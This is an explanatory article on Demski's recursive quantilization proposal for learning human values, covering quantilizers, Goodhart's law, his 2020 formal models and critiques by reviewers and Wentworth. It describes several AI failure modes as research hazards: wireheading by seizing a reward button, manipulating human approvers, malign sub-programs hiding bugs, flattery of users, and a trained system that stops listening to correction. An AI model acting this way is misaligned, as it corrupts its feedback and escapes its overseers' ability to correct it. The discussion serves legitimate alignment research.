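# Recursive quantilization: Abram Demski's proposal for learning human values at every level

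## Quantilizers and the 2018 idea of using them at every level

Recursive quantilization is a proposal for an AI system that learns what people value, learns how to learn it, and so on, with no fixed top level. Abram Demski sketched the idea in a 2018 post while he was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The proposal is built from quantilizers. A quantilizer picks at random from the best few percent of a trusted set of options, whereas an ordinary optimizer picks the single best one. Demski suggested using quantilizers both to choose actions and to choose which options to trust.

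### Why learning values leaves a specification problem

Value learning means having a machine infer what people want from evidence such as their behavior, their ratings or their answers to questions. The alternative is for programmers to write the goal by hand, but written goals leave things out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the paper that introduced quantilizers, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. The programmers didn't want a crash, but they left that out of the goal, and a strong enough optimizer will exploit any such omission.

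The general pattern is called Goodhart's law. A measure that stands in for a goal stops tracking the goal when someone optimizes the measure hard. Jessica Taylor, the MIRI researcher who devised the quantilizer, illustrates it in *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) with a paperclip factory. Among ordinary factories, one that makes more paperclips usually serves its owner better, but one that makes an extremely high number is probably doing something its owner would hate. The correlation holds over the ordinary range and fails at the extremes, where a maximizer searches.

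Wireheading is the version of this failure that matters most for value learning. An AI wireheads when it raises its reward or feedback signal directly, without doing what the signal was meant to reward. For example, if a system gets its score from a button that a supervisor presses, it can score very well by seizing the button. A value-learning system gets everything it knows about values through such a channel, so corrupting the channel also corrupts the system's goal.

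Having an algorithm learn the goal moves the difficulty up a level, because a person still has to write the rule for treating behavior as evidence of values. *The Pointers Problem*, a post that separates several difficulties in getting a machine to aim at human values, lists among the problems of identifiability Stuart Armstrong's "no free lunch" argument that standard machine learning methods cannot, on their own, extract a person's values from data. Behavior depends on both what a person wants and how well she pursues it, and the data determine only the combination. A chess player who loses may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well, and watching more of her games would not show which. The programmers therefore have to supply an assumption about how people err, which cannot come from the data. If that assumption is slightly wrong, the system will optimize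 slightly wrong values with its full strength.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Taylor's paper, "Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization", assumes an imperfect goal and examines how hard a system can safely optimize for it. The method uses a value function, V, which scores options and may score some of them badly wrong. It also uses a safe distribution, S, which gives each option a probability and is assumed to contain few catastrophic options. For example, S might weight each action by how likely a human would be to take it.

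The quantilizer ranks the options by V, keeps those that make up the top fraction q of the probability in S, and picks one at random in proportion to how much of that fraction it fills. Suppose S gives option A a probability of 1/4, B 1/2 and C 1/4, and V ranks A above B above C. With q at 1/4, the quantilizer always picks A. With q at 1/2, it picks A and B equally often. With q at 3/8, it picks A twice as often as B, because A contributes 1/4 to the 3/8 and B contributes the remaining 1/8. When q is 1, the quantilizer just samples from S, and as q shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer.

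A short argument gives the safety guarantee. An option a that survives the cut has a new probability of at most S(a)/q, because the quantilizer has thrown away everything outside the top fraction q and scaled up what remains. An option that fails the cut has probability zero. So no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under S. Write c for the total probability of the catastrophic options under S. Adding up over those options gives:

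chance of catastrophe under the quantilizer ≤ c/q

The argument doesn't depend on the value function V, so the bound holds however bad V is. The worst case arises when V ranks every catastrophic option at the top.

If there are 10,000 equally likely plans and 10 are catastrophic, c is 0.001. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer draws from the top 1,000 plans. At worst, these include all 10 catastrophic plans, and the chance of drawing one is 1%. With q at 0.01, it draws from the top 100 plans, and the worst case is 10%. With q at 0.001, it draws from the top 10 plans, which could all be catastrophic, so the bound is 100% and gives no protection. The risk would stay at 0.1% for every q if V had no bearing on which plans are catastrophic. Goodhart's law makes that unsafe to assume, because a plan that seizes the feedback channel may well be both catastrophic and top-scoring.

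The same reasoning covers costs of any size. According to MIRI, a quantilizer drawing from the top 10% of actions has at most 10 times the expected cost of relying on S itself, and one drawing from the top 1% has at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are the best possible procedure of this kind. Suppose another rule gave an option a a probability greater than S(a)/q. If a cost fell on that option alone, the rule's expected cost would be more than 1/q times that of S, which breaks the limit. Any rule that respects the limit for every conceivable cost must therefore keep the probability of each option at or below S(a)/q. The way to score highest on V under that cap is to fill the best options up to it, starting from the top, which is what a quantilizer does.

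The optimality result implies that a designer who knows only that S is safe, and nothing about where V fails, cannot do better than quantilize. To do better, Demski's later proposals would need some further source of information.

In *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor reached the same procedure from Goodhart's law. Suppose that V overrates options only slightly on average when they are sampled from S. V can still be enormously wrong about rare options. An option with a 1 in 10,000 chance under S can be overrated by 10,000 times the permitted average, and a maximizer may choose that option. If the designer assumes the worst about where the errors lie, the best policy is again a quantilizer with some setting of q, or doing nothing if even the quantilizer cannot guarantee a positive result. On this reading, a safe distribution is one on which the value function is mostly right, and Demski's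 2018 post uses the idea in nearly that form.

Quantilizers also address a standard objection to satisficing, the older idea of accepting any option that clears a threshold. A satisficer might build a maximizer and let it take over, because that is an excellent way to clear the threshold. A quantilizer will rarely do this if S gives delegating to a maximizer very little probability. MIRI applies the same reasoning to a system that has to cure cancer. If S gives very little weight to lowering cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness, the system is unlikely to choose that plan, even when it scores highly under V.

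The method needs an S that is both safe and useful. If a robot has to make coffee and S consists of random motor commands, nearly every sample will just make the robot twitch, and finding a competent one would take a q so small that the bound becomes too weak to be useful. If S instead imitates people who steer the robot by joystick and succeed about half the time, the top quarter of that behavior should be better than the average, with at most four times the original risk.

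When a quantilizer is based on imitating humans, a very good predictor of a particular person may assign nearly all the probability to one action, leaving almost nothing to select among. One possible repair is to vary the circumstances a little, such as the order in which the person sees the choices or the temperature of the room, and collect the different actions that result. This probably works for many decisions, but it works badly when the circumstance being varied is a reason to choose differently, as room temperature is when deciding whether to wear a jacket.

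The theorems also cover only one kind of hidden error. Ryan Carey, in *When to use quantilization* (2019), points out that they apply where the part of true value missing from V is never positive, so V can omit harms but not benefits. If low-scoring options in S carry large benefits that V omits, the quantilizer discards those options, and the bound does not account for the loss. Carey's reason for expecting the method to work at all is that a person writing a reward function may forget many possible failures but ought not to forget the mistakes she frequently makes. That assumption seems fair for routine tasks but is less reassuring for tasks no human has done before, where there are no frequent mistakes to remember. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

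### Going meta without end

Demski came to the subject through the problem of wireheading. In earlier posts on what he called stable pointers to value, he had arranged several approaches into a loose hierarchy. Each approach revised the feedback loop to remove the incentive to wirehead. None solved the problem, but each changed it, sometimes so much that "wireheading" no longer seemed the right word.

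Suppose the designers of the system with the approval button stop rewarding button presses and instead have it choose plans that it predicts a human would approve of. The system no longer gains anything by seizing the button. But it now searches a large space for plans that look good to humans, and some of the plans that look best will look that way because they manipulate people by exploiting quirks of human psychology.

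A conversation with Lawrence Chan, another AI safety researcher, suggested a way to describe what the revisions had in common. Chan talked about solving problems by "going meta", a strategy he mostly distrusted. In his example, the identifiability problem prevents anyone from extracting human values by treating the task as an ordinary learning problem, but it is not entirely implausible that a machine could learn to learn them. People would look at examples of other people trying to do things and label each one with the values it expresses. The labels would supply what the chess player's games lack, a human judgment about what she was after. If that went wrong too, one could repeat the move and learn how to learn to learn.

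Demski read the suggestion as an extension of what machine learning already does, which is to take over other research fields by replacing hand-made hypotheses with automated learning. That seems like a poor approach to many problems in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One response is to apply the approach again and have the machine learn how humans would solve those problems. Most work on "learning to learn" aims to speed up ordinary learning and keeps its objective fixed. Demski instead assumes that the bottom-level objective is insufficient, so the system needs new feedback at the meta-level about which ways of solving the bottom-level problem are acceptable.

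He then asked what happens when the move is repeated without end, or in his terms, what its fixed point is. He asked because a single step up never suffices. Learning at any level requires a search for hypotheses that fit the feedback, since search is more or less the only known way to produce intelligent behavior. Searching a large space brings back Goodhart's law and may also turn up what Demski called optimization daemons, candidate solutions that are themselves optimizers with aims of their own. Each step up therefore adds a new search with the same problems. Demski hoped to handle all the levels together, so that feedback governs the search at every level except the lowest, where the system would rely on "extremely simple operations which we trust".

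Recursive quantilization was his attempt to make this a little more formal. It starts from the weak point in Taylor's scheme, which is that designers with an imperfect value function may believe it is accurate enough on some distribution but not know which one. The system then has to learn the distribution by searching among candidates for one that fits human feedback. That search is as open to Goodhart's law as any other, so the system should quantilize it. But a quantilizer needs a safe distribution to draw from, which here is a distribution over distributions, and nobody knows that one either. The system has to learn it through another search, which it should also quantilize, and so on at each higher level.

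Demski listed the first three levels:

- At the object level, the system considers plans for achieving high utility.
- At the first meta-level, it considers distributions that contain only plans which the utility function evaluates correctly.
- At the second meta-level, it considers distributions that contain only those distributions over plans which the first meta-level's learning algorithm can be expected to evaluate correctly.

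In the cancer example, the object level holds research plans. The first meta-level holds collections of plans, such as "the sort of thing a reputable laboratory might propose", and the task is to find a collection with no plan that the scoring function badly overrates. The second meta-level holds families of such collections, and the task is to find a family within which the system can be trusted to tell good collections from bad ones. Demski's definitions are stricter than Taylor's because they require distributions containing only well-judged members, while she tolerated a few catastrophic options in S and bounded the damage. A learning process is unlikely to meet this requirement exactly, and the 2018 post does not work out what happens to the c/q bound when errors at one level feed into the next.

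The system would begin with very broad priors, treating a great many distributions as possibly safe, and so would barely optimize at all. A quantilizer that hardly optimizes is safe only if the distribution it samples from is safe, and at the start nobody has established that. In the early phase, the system would therefore rely on a default strategy, written by human programmers, of asking people questions. As far as its limited optimization allowed, it would favor the questions that resolve the most important ambiguities, and it could optimize harder as the answers came in. The answers would provide the further information that Taylor's optimality theorem requires.

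Learning each level of an infinite stack from scratch would be unmanageable. Demski proposed that the system generalize across levels and in effect learn a single safe distribution for all of them, capturing something like the human notion of a "non-fishy" way of going about things. This has some intuitive support. A person who objects to a research plan because it manipulates the review board would probably object to a method of choosing research plans that favors manipulative ones, for much the same reason. It is less clear whether this similarity continues at higher levels.

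Readers of the post disagreed about whether the higher levels are easier to learn. One thought that the space of concepts is smaller at higher levels, so learning there should be easier and generalize better. Another replied that, on a naive count, there are exponentially more distributions over distributions than there are distributions, though a strong preference for simple hypotheses would reduce the number. This second reader thought the higher levels only look smaller because people are worse at telling their contents apart. For example, it is often easier to work out the consequences of a particular action than those of adopting an ethical system, and metaethics seems more confused than ethics. The first reader largely agreed and made a weaker claim, that the space of concepts should be smaller at the meta-level if good feedback is available there. That condition may be hard to meet,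 since Demski's own most pressing worry was that people would have a lot of trouble giving feedback even slightly above the bottom level.

Demski introduced the scheme as "a fairly hopeless idea" that he wanted to pursue anyway. He said that it did not capture everything he would want from the endless version of Chan's move, and called it "very loose". The part he worked out takes the value function as given and learns only the distribution, although his motivation for the scheme included refining the estimated utility function and the notion of what it means to learn one. He also did not specify how an answer about one level should change the system's beliefs about another.

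### The objection from epistemic circularity

One commenter on the 2018 post argued that the system eventually needs to know about a distribution on which it cannot go any more meta. In the commenter's view, going further would be equivalent to solving the problem of the criterion, discovering the universal prior or grounding induction in general, which nobody can do. The problem of the criterion is an old puzzle about knowledge. To tell which beliefs are true, one needs a reliable method, but to tell which methods are reliable, one needs some true beliefs to test them on. A universal prior would be a set of starting probabilities, covering every hypothesis, that suits any learner in any world.

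Philosophers call this kind of loop epistemic circularity. *Epistemic Circularity*, a short post on the subject, connects it with a "free variable" in the theory of knowledge. The argument is that no single way of knowing can be both complete and consistent, so anyone who wants to know things must choose between ways of knowing. The commenter on Demski's post used the same term, saying that going meta can helpfully reduce the number of free variables a designer has to think about, but that some will remain.

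Recursive quantilization has several of them. One is the broad initial prior, which isn't neutral because it has to weight distributions somehow. Even the usual recipe of favoring hypotheses with short computer programs depends on the programming language. Others are the default strategy for asking questions and the rule for how much optimization a given amount of evidence justifies. If any of these is bad enough, the system may never ask the question that would have exposed the fault.

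The objection shows that the recursion cannot supply its own foundation, but Demski had not claimed that it could. His version rests on simple trusted operations, and the commenter granted that every approach to learning faces the same circularity. The open question between them is how much the starting point has to get right. Ordinary engineering judgment might be enough if the starting point only has to keep the system cautious and asking questions until people have corrected it. But if it already has to distinguish safe distributions from unsafe ones, the designers need to begin with the very thing they set out to learn. Settling this would take a model of how the levels affect one another, and none existed in 2018.

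## The first formal model, November 2020

Demski published the first formal model in November 2020, in *Learning Normativity*. Most of the post sets out a wider research agenda. He presented recursive quantilizers near the end as a proof of concept, because he feared his requirements would otherwise look impossible to meet.

### Correct behavior without a definition

Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behavior, roughly what people mean by "should". His main example is language. A child learning English hears a lot of it, mostly correct, but with some mistakes that she has to learn not to copy. Adults can tell her whether a sentence is right, though they sometimes misjudge. They can also state rules, but they don't know all of them, and the ones they can state have exceptions. Usage, judgments and rules all provide information about correct English, and children learn it even though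 none of the three defines it.

Imitation alone would not be enough, because a system that only imitates human text also reproduces the typing errors. But people could recognize a system that wrote better than they do by its perfect spelling and clearer arguments. Demski also separates norms from values. Norms result from complex negotiation between people, so they need not maximize anything.

In June 2021, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret reviewed Demski's agenda as part of *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, their attempt to learn what peer review of alignment research posts might look like. Perret, who wrote the review, objected to the example, arguing that language as a whole has no single correct usage. Newspapers differ in how they treat facts, and what readers accept in fiction varies by genre. A system could outdo humans at many such tasks without getting closer to any one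 ideal. Much of the example still holds, because an editor can tell a bad news report from a good one without a complete rulebook. But the objection does mean that a learner would have to work out which norm a given piece of feedback is about.

### Nine criteria

Demski drew nine criteria for a learning system from examples like this one. The first, *no perfect feedback*, is that any single label, demonstration or instruction may be wrong. The system should also accept *uncertain feedback*. A rater might label an image as 90% likely to be a cat, or give only the strength of her evidence and let the system work out the final probability. Either way, later evidence can overturn the label. The more demanding criterion of *reinterpretable feedback* requires that the system be able to learn that a rater is less reliable right before lunch, or that by "weird" she often means unusual but sometimes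 means bad.

A system that can revise what its feedback means has no fixed loss function, the score that a learning algorithm is designed to minimize. Demski also made this a criterion, *no perfect loss function*, under which designers never expect to write down a score they would be happy to see fully optimized, whether it measures values, the learning of values or anything at a higher level. *Learning at all levels* is worthwhile because people have something useful, if approximate, to teach at each level. *Between-level sharing* carries over from the 2018 sketch. Demski's example of a rule that helps at nearly every level is the preference for simple hypotheses.

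The remaining criteria concern how the system reaches its answers. *Process-level feedback* lets people object to a method even when they cannot fault the answer. Demski argues for it using the example of wireheading. Suppose a system learns a model that predicts its rewards. The most accurate model will be one in which the rewards come from the reward button, because they do. However carefully the supervisor presses the button, the rewards will fit this model, so she has to be able to reject the model itself. *Whole-process feedback* lets her give feedback on every part of the system that adapts, including the part that handles her feedback. Finally, *learned generalization of process feedback* requires the system to learn broader lessons from each correction.

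Ordinary Bayesian learning does not generalize in this way. Suppose hypotheses A1 and A2 share a flaw and have a probability of 0.2 each, while an unrelated hypothesis B has 0.6. If a person strikes out A1, the remaining probabilities scale up to add to 1, so A2 rises to 0.25 and B to 0.75. The correction makes the other flawed hypothesis more likely. Demski makes this point with Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner that treats every computer program as a hypothesis. In Solomonoff induction, deleting one program raises the probability of others that begin with the same code.

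In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), Demski explained why he wanted to meet the criteria together. One of his arguments starts from process-level feedback. People can't inspect every hypothesis, so the system has to generalize from the ones they reject. Adding a second level of hypotheses about which first-level hypotheses are harmful isn't enough, because the second-level hypotheses may be harmful just as often and people would have no way to correct them. Feedback therefore has to reach the whole process. If the feedback at each level serves as data for the next, the system is learning at all levels. It then has to share what it learns between levels, because people can give explicit feedback on only a limited number of levels, and high uncertainty at the upper levels would make learning at the lower ones almost impossible.

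One reader thought a couple of people working part-time could probably solve the problem in a few years. The reader's design had a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts and modifies the system, occasionally including the component itself. Demski agreed that the obstacle might not be large but explained why it was not trivial. How much the system endorses a hypothesis can depend on how much it endorses that same hypothesis. A new observation also shifts some hypotheses directly, and these then shift the others they count for or against. He added that each criterion might have an easy answer on its own, but the answers might not combine.

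### From one quantilizer to a tree

A quantilizer needs a value function V, a safe distribution S and a setting for q. Demski wanted the system to learn all three, choosing each by quantilizing. Using a separate quantilizer for each would add three quantilizers with nine inputs between them, then nine more with 27 inputs, and so on. He avoided this by combining everything in one type of object, the "unified type for all arguments", or UTAA. A UTAA contains an output, such as a plan or a piece of text, together with a V, an S and a q. It would have to be a program or neural network that can produce these on demand, since nobody could store V as a table of every possible score.

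A single step takes three UTAAs. The quantilizer uses V from the first, S from the second and q from the third. S is now a distribution over UTAAs, and the quantilizer picks one at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, as ranked by V. The result is a fourth UTAA. A user can read its output as an answer, or the UTAA can serve as an input to another step.

Each of the three inputs can come from an earlier step with three inputs of its own, so the steps form a tree. A tree with n layers of steps begins with 3ⁿ UTAAs (59,049 for ten layers), which the system draws independently from an initial distribution. The last step selects the answer, and the earlier steps select the standards for selecting it. Since every layer handles the same kind of object, a lesson about UTAAs can apply to every layer.

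### Stationary distributions and where they come from

Demski wanted a tree so large that another layer would make no difference. The UTAAs it produces would then follow what he called a stationary distribution. Drawing three UTAAs independently from such a distribution and quantilizing gives a result with the same distribution. He borrowed the idea from Markov chains, which are random processes where each state depends only on the one before. These often settle into fixed proportions if they run for long enough. Because each UTAA depends on three predecessors instead of one, his model has the structure of a tree rather than a chain.

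A stationary distribution is not necessarily a good one. Demski expected "lots of crazy fixed points", and it is easy to construct one from a UTAA whose safe distribution contains only itself. Three copies of this UTAA will produce another copy, regardless of its output or how bad its value function is, so a distribution made up entirely of copies is stationary.

Demski selected among the stationary distributions by specifying an initial distribution and running the tree until it settled. The possible initial distributions are easy to describe, whereas the stationary ones are hard to find. This method can still reach every stationary distribution, because the process can start in one. Some starting points may never settle, and he suggested that a cutoff on program size, or something similar, could deal with that formally.

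To show how the starting point matters, Demski used a biased coin with sides labelled 1 and 0. Two flips give a result of 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, an operation known as XOR. If each flip has probability p of landing on 1, the result is 1 with probability 2p(1−p). Demski's example has one round. Repeating it, with each round's probability of a 1 becoming the next coin's bias, gives a toy illustration of the tree, with two inputs instead of three and no quantilizing. The bias stops changing when p = 2p(1−p), which is true at 0 and 0.5. If it starts at 0.1, it moves to 0.18, 0.295, 0.416, 0.486 and on toward 0.5.

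A coin that always lands 0 stays at 0. A coin that always lands 1 also goes to 0, because two 1s match. In a Markov chain, an even mixture of two starting points ends at the average of their separate results, which here would be 0, but the mixed coin stays at 0.5. UTAAs may likewise behave differently in combination, so a designer who is unsure which initial distribution to use cannot just ask which single UTAA to start from.

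The toy case also has an unstable fixed point. A coin that lands 1 only once in a thousand flips will be within 0.001 of 0.5 after a dozen rounds. A rare flaw among UTAAs could spread like this or die out, depending on how well the other UTAAs recognize it, which the toy case does not model.

### How feedback changes the system

The system's beliefs are probabilities over initial distributions. Feedback against a UTAA lowers the probability of the initial distributions that tend to produce it. Suppose two candidates are equally probable, and trees grown from the first produce an objectionable UTAA 40% of the time, compared with 10% for the second. On one natural reading of Demski's rule, the system multiplies their probabilities by 0.6 and 0.9, the chances of avoiding that UTAA. After normalization, the second candidate's probability rises from 50% to 60%. The method takes a lot of computation,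 because the only known way to find those percentages is to run a huge tree many times.

Many kinds of feedback fit this scheme. If a person marks an output as bad, the system updates against every UTAA that contains it. The system can also use records of human behavior to test whether a UTAA's safe distribution resembles what people do. When people give feedback on how to judge safe distributions, the system checks how one UTAA's value function scores another's safe distribution, and the update changes which safe distribution reaches the final step. People can also give feedback on how to judge value functions, or on how to judge those judgments. Value functions may examine the source code of other UTAAs, so people could teach the system to give suspicious code a very low score.

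### Demski's assessment and the two main failures

Demski scored the model against his own criteria:

| Criterion | His assessment |
|---|---|
| No perfect feedback | Not addressed directly |
| Uncertain feedback | No method given, but easy to add |
| Reinterpretable feedback | A big failing |
| No perfect loss function | Very strong, because a quantilizer never fully trusts its value function |
| Learning at all levels | Very strong, thanks to the recursion |
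| Between-level sharing | Strong, though he barely explained how |
| Process-level feedback | Strong |
| Whole-process feedback | Partial |
| Learned generalization of process feedback | Strong |

These are Demski's own judgments of a design that nobody had built, and he offered no theorems to support them. On the last criterion, for example, he was unsure how feedback against a particular UTAA relates to general feedback about judging UTAAs, and he wanted a proof that the two are equivalent.

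Demski thought the lack of reinterpretable feedback was the most serious problem. Someone has to translate each piece of feedback into an update about UTAAs, and that translation is fixed. For example, a rater might call a plan "weird", and the system might count this against the UTAAs that proposed it, then later learn that she only meant the plan was unusual. That knowledge is in the value functions inside the UTAAs, but the update was made outside them, so the mistake remains. Better value functions may help the system interpret other data it passes to UTAAs as input, but they don't change how it responds to feedback given through the main channel. He concluded that the learning-to-learn in the model was "somewhat limited/shallow".

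The other failure concerns whole-process feedback. Demski had hoped that stationary distributions would merge all the levels into one, but the initial distribution remained as a top level. If most of its members are malign, they can select successors that look innocent but contain subtle bugs, and these successors can pass the bugs on to every later generation. By the time the tree settles, no UTAA in the stationary distribution contains the original malign code, so an update against that code has no effect. Similarly, the coin that always lands 1 leaves no 1s after one round, so someone who looked only at the results could not distinguish it from a coin that always lands 0.

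People could still penalize the successors if they recognized the harm, but the malign UTAAs selected successors that look harmless. Direct feedback on the initial distribution might remove particular malign members, but no higher level selects those members, so the system cannot attribute the problem to a selection process and learns nothing general from the correction. Demski revised the model to repair both failures in a December 2020 post, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, where he described himself as "caught in the middle" between whole-process feedback and learned generalization.

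In November Demski could see only one solution: drop the separate starting point and assign probabilities directly to stationary distributions. An update against a malign UTAA would then apply wherever that UTAA occurred, and would also count against any UTAA that helped to select it. But he did not know how to find those distributions without running possibly malign code, which is dangerous because a malign program might exploit a weakness in the computer even if the system gives it a tiny probability. People also could not judge such programs without much better tools for understanding them.

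### Wentworth's alternative

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that he had worked on a problem he thought was the same and had reached a different solution. He wanted the system to assume from the start that someone is trying to communicate with it. *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* develops the idea with a guessing game. In the game, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle. She wants Bob to know which, but she may only send "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe".

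Taken literally, "red" leaves Bob with even odds between the triangle and the circle. But Alice would have said "round" if she had the circle, so "red" must mean the triangle. The remark about the pipe, which is literally true of all three objects, must then mean the square. Wentworth expresses this reasoning as a formula, where X is the object, "M" is the message and P₀ is Bob's literal reading:

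P(X | "M") ∝ P("M" maximizes P(X | "M"), given X) × P₀(X | "M")

Bob's interpretation appears on both sides of the formula because Alice chooses her message by predicting how he will interpret it. As with stationary distributions, the formula has many solutions. Wentworth selects one by starting from the literal reading and repeating the calculation, which settles after one round in this game.

In the version for AI, people's feedback and training data are the messages, and the system uses a rough model of how humans choose their words. Its source code could be a message too, which might let it recognize a bug as something the programmers didn't intend. Wentworth hoped this would create a basin of attraction, so that a system that started close enough to the right interpretation would correct its remaining errors. He also said the idea solved basically none of the core problems of alignment,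 because the system still needs a good enough model of people and what they value. If everything is open to revision, the system also has no fixed assumptions to fall back on when it starts too far from the right interpretation.

Demski agreed that his model did not treat feedback as an attempt to communicate, and that Wentworth, unlike him, had made a start on reinterpretable feedback. But he thought communication was the wrong place to begin, because the designers would have to hard-code one model of it and the system could never get beyond that model. He preferred to work out what learning at every level means first, and then teach the system about communication. Treating the source code as a message might allow the system to revise the built-in model, but he thought this would be very difficult. Wentworth largely accepted the criticism, writing that his strategy relies on the system outgrowing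 its first model of communication and that "we have essentially no theory to back that up".

### The reviewers on the regress

The 2021 reviewers also doubted that Demski had found a way to end the regress. Perret argued that learning a mapping from what people say to what they mean merely restates the problem, since the system has to learn the mapping from feedback that it can't fully trust. Merging all the levels into one learner leaves open what will correct the learner's use of its shared rules. Merging them also assumes that the useful information across all the levels is finite, so that higher levels eventually stop adding anything important.

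The reviewers also complained that Demski had not defined "feedback" or "process", and they thought the technical material on quantilizers belonged in a separate post. They said he had not shown that the criteria were necessary for safety, although they noted that he had since supplied further arguments. They did not expect a research agenda to have solved its own problems, and they were hopeful about the direction.

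They granted that a single level able to take feedback about itself would stop the regress. But its conclusions would depend heavily on its initial prior, and Perret saw no guarantee that different self-examining systems would agree about feedback or norms. Demski's model also depends on where it starts, since different initial distributions can settle into different stationary ones, and he had no method for choosing a safe starting point.

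## The revised model of December 2020 and the dispute over human feedback

In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski replaced the UTAA with a question-answering system (QAS). A user can ask a QAS about her own problem, and the procedure can query it for a safe distribution over QASs or for a value function that scores them. He described an ideal version that assumes unlimited computing power, then a practical procedure for approximating it.

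### The ideal

Humans first supply a safe distribution over QASs and a value function. The system quantilizes with this pair to get a new distribution over QASs. In every later round, it draws two QASs independently from the previous round's distribution, takes the safe distribution from one and the value function from the other, and quantilizes again. This continues until another round would change nothing. Demski had no new suggestion for setting q, which could stay fixed or come from a third QAS.

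The main change from November is that a human value function now judges the initial distribution, so malign members of that distribution can't shape later rounds without getting past human feedback. A QAS also never scores itself. Its judge comes from a separate branch of the tree and may catch mistakes that the QAS would overlook, although all the branches start from the same human inputs and could miss the same mistakes.

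The first value function can be crude. Demski suggested one that turns explicit feedback, such as ratings, into a score and ignores written comments and context. He saw no need to build language understanding into it, because explicit feedback can train the QASs to understand comments. Value functions from later QASs would have access to the same record and should interpret it better.

The record would include a large body of people's answers to questions, which would give the QASs most of their general knowledge. People would also inspect the code or neural network of particular QASs and label them "ok" or "bad", sometimes using toy examples made to show a fault. They could also watch a QAS run and label individual steps as bad. The QASs would have to learn to imitate these inspections, since they would be judging one another.

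### The practical version

Running the ideal directly would be far too expensive. A tree with 20 rounds after the first would begin with 2²⁰ first-round QASs, or about a million, to produce a single final one. Demski's practical version avoids this by training a cheaper model to stand in for each round:

1. Quantilize the human-supplied safe distribution using the human-supplied value function.
2. Distill the result, which means training a cheaper model to generate QASs with roughly the same probabilities.
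3. Draw two QASs independently from the model. Ask one for a value function and the other for a safe distribution, and quantilize with them. Repeated draws define a new distribution over QASs.
4. Distill that distribution into a new model.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the model stops changing.

Demski expected this to reach the same equilibrium as the ideal if the distillation were perfect. He gave no proof that it would settle.

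### Following one piece of feedback

Suppose a user asks for comments on her business plan, and a QAS calls the plan brilliant. She rates the answer as bad and comments, "do not reward flattery". The first value function ignores the comment but counts the rating, so any QAS that would give this answer loses points. People can also label a QAS as bad if its value function gives the answer a high score or fails to penalize other QASs for scoring it highly.

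A crude score might count the same rating against similar answers, so a QAS could lose points for truthfully telling the next user that her plan is good. In later rounds, value functions that interpret the comment correctly should stop penalizing honest praise, because the first user objected to undeserved praise.

Demski wanted both stages. He used "robust listening" to mean that the system never reaches a state where it completely ignores people, so they can always correct it, and "arbitrary reinterpretation" to mean that it may completely revise its view of what their feedback meant. The two conflict, because a system that can give feedback any meaning can explain all of it away. His solution was to make the first round obey feedback literally and let later rounds reinterpret it. The final result would depend on the literal reading, because later rounds build on the first, but it would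 also reflect the more careful reading.

This gives people less control than Demski suggested. He wrote that direct feedback would rule out the offending QASs in the first round, but that happens only if enough others score better. With q at 1%, the quantilizer selects from the top 1% of the safe distribution. If QASs that avoid flattery make up only 0.5% of that distribution, at least half of the top 1% will still flatter. The procedure also doesn't guarantee that later rounds will preserve the effect of this feedback.

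### Why the practical version may stop listening

The ideal assumes that all the feedback is available before the first round. In practice, people would have to see what the system does before correcting it, so most of the feedback on how QASs judge one another might arrive partway through.

Demski pictured training as movement on a chart, with human input on one axis and rounds of amplification on the other. Many rounds with very little input would probably produce nonsense. A moderate amount of input might put the system on the right track, but with a high risk of producing capable, malign agents. With enough input, he hoped the system would become corrigible, meaning open to human correction, and reach good results regardless. The safest path would therefore be to add a lot of feedback early and amplify slowly.

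A partly amplified system may misread new feedback because it interprets that feedback with its current value functions. If the complaint about flattery arrives after ten rounds, the system may conclude that users enjoy praise and that this one was in a bad mood. Demski warned that such a system could "easily stop listening" on important matters where it was sure people were mistaken. Early in training, he would often restart from scratch with the new feedback included. Later, it would be hard to know whether the system could still take correction. He wanted an engineering solution, perhaps training the system to aim for the result that restarting with all its current knowledge would produce.

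### Comparison with HCH and iterated amplification

The two-part design follows the work of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose ideal is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers exactly as she would if she had the same machine. She can therefore consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies.

Iterated amplification is the training method that should approximate this. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines amplification as a human answering a question with access to a model. In the simplest version, the model learns to imitate these answers, the human uses the improved model to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

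In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. A hand-coded algorithm took the human's place and broke each question into easier ones. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break questions down, while the model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them. The experiments show that this kind of training can be stable without an outside measure of success. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that they don't show whether people can break down real problems well enough. Demski's post has no comparable experiment.

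In amplification, a human decides at every stage which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Demski thought this probably helps with safety but may limit what the system can do, because the system depends on people's skill at breaking problems down. In recursive quantilization, the system starts by imitating human answers and people supervise it, but it may improve the reasoning process itself. If people think HCH is the right ideal, the system should come to approximate HCH, and Demski would count it as a failure if it couldn't.

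Some readers asked whether these improvements could simply be given as advice to the human in HCH. Demski doubted it. To stay safe, the human has to follow restrictions, such as never simulating an unrestricted search through a large space of hypotheses, and nobody has written the full list. She can ask the machine how to approach a question, but she needs a good strategy for doing so, and if she keeps asking how to ask, she never gets an answer. The human could therefore be a bottleneck. But Demski's system needs safety restrictions too, and it has to learn them from people who cannot yet state them all.

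### Information that people cannot check

Christiano calls information inaccessible when there is no good way to train a machine to report it. For example, a language model may need to represent what a writer was thinking in order to predict her next sentence. People can check the prediction but can't directly check a report of her thoughts. An advanced AI might also use concepts that no human has.

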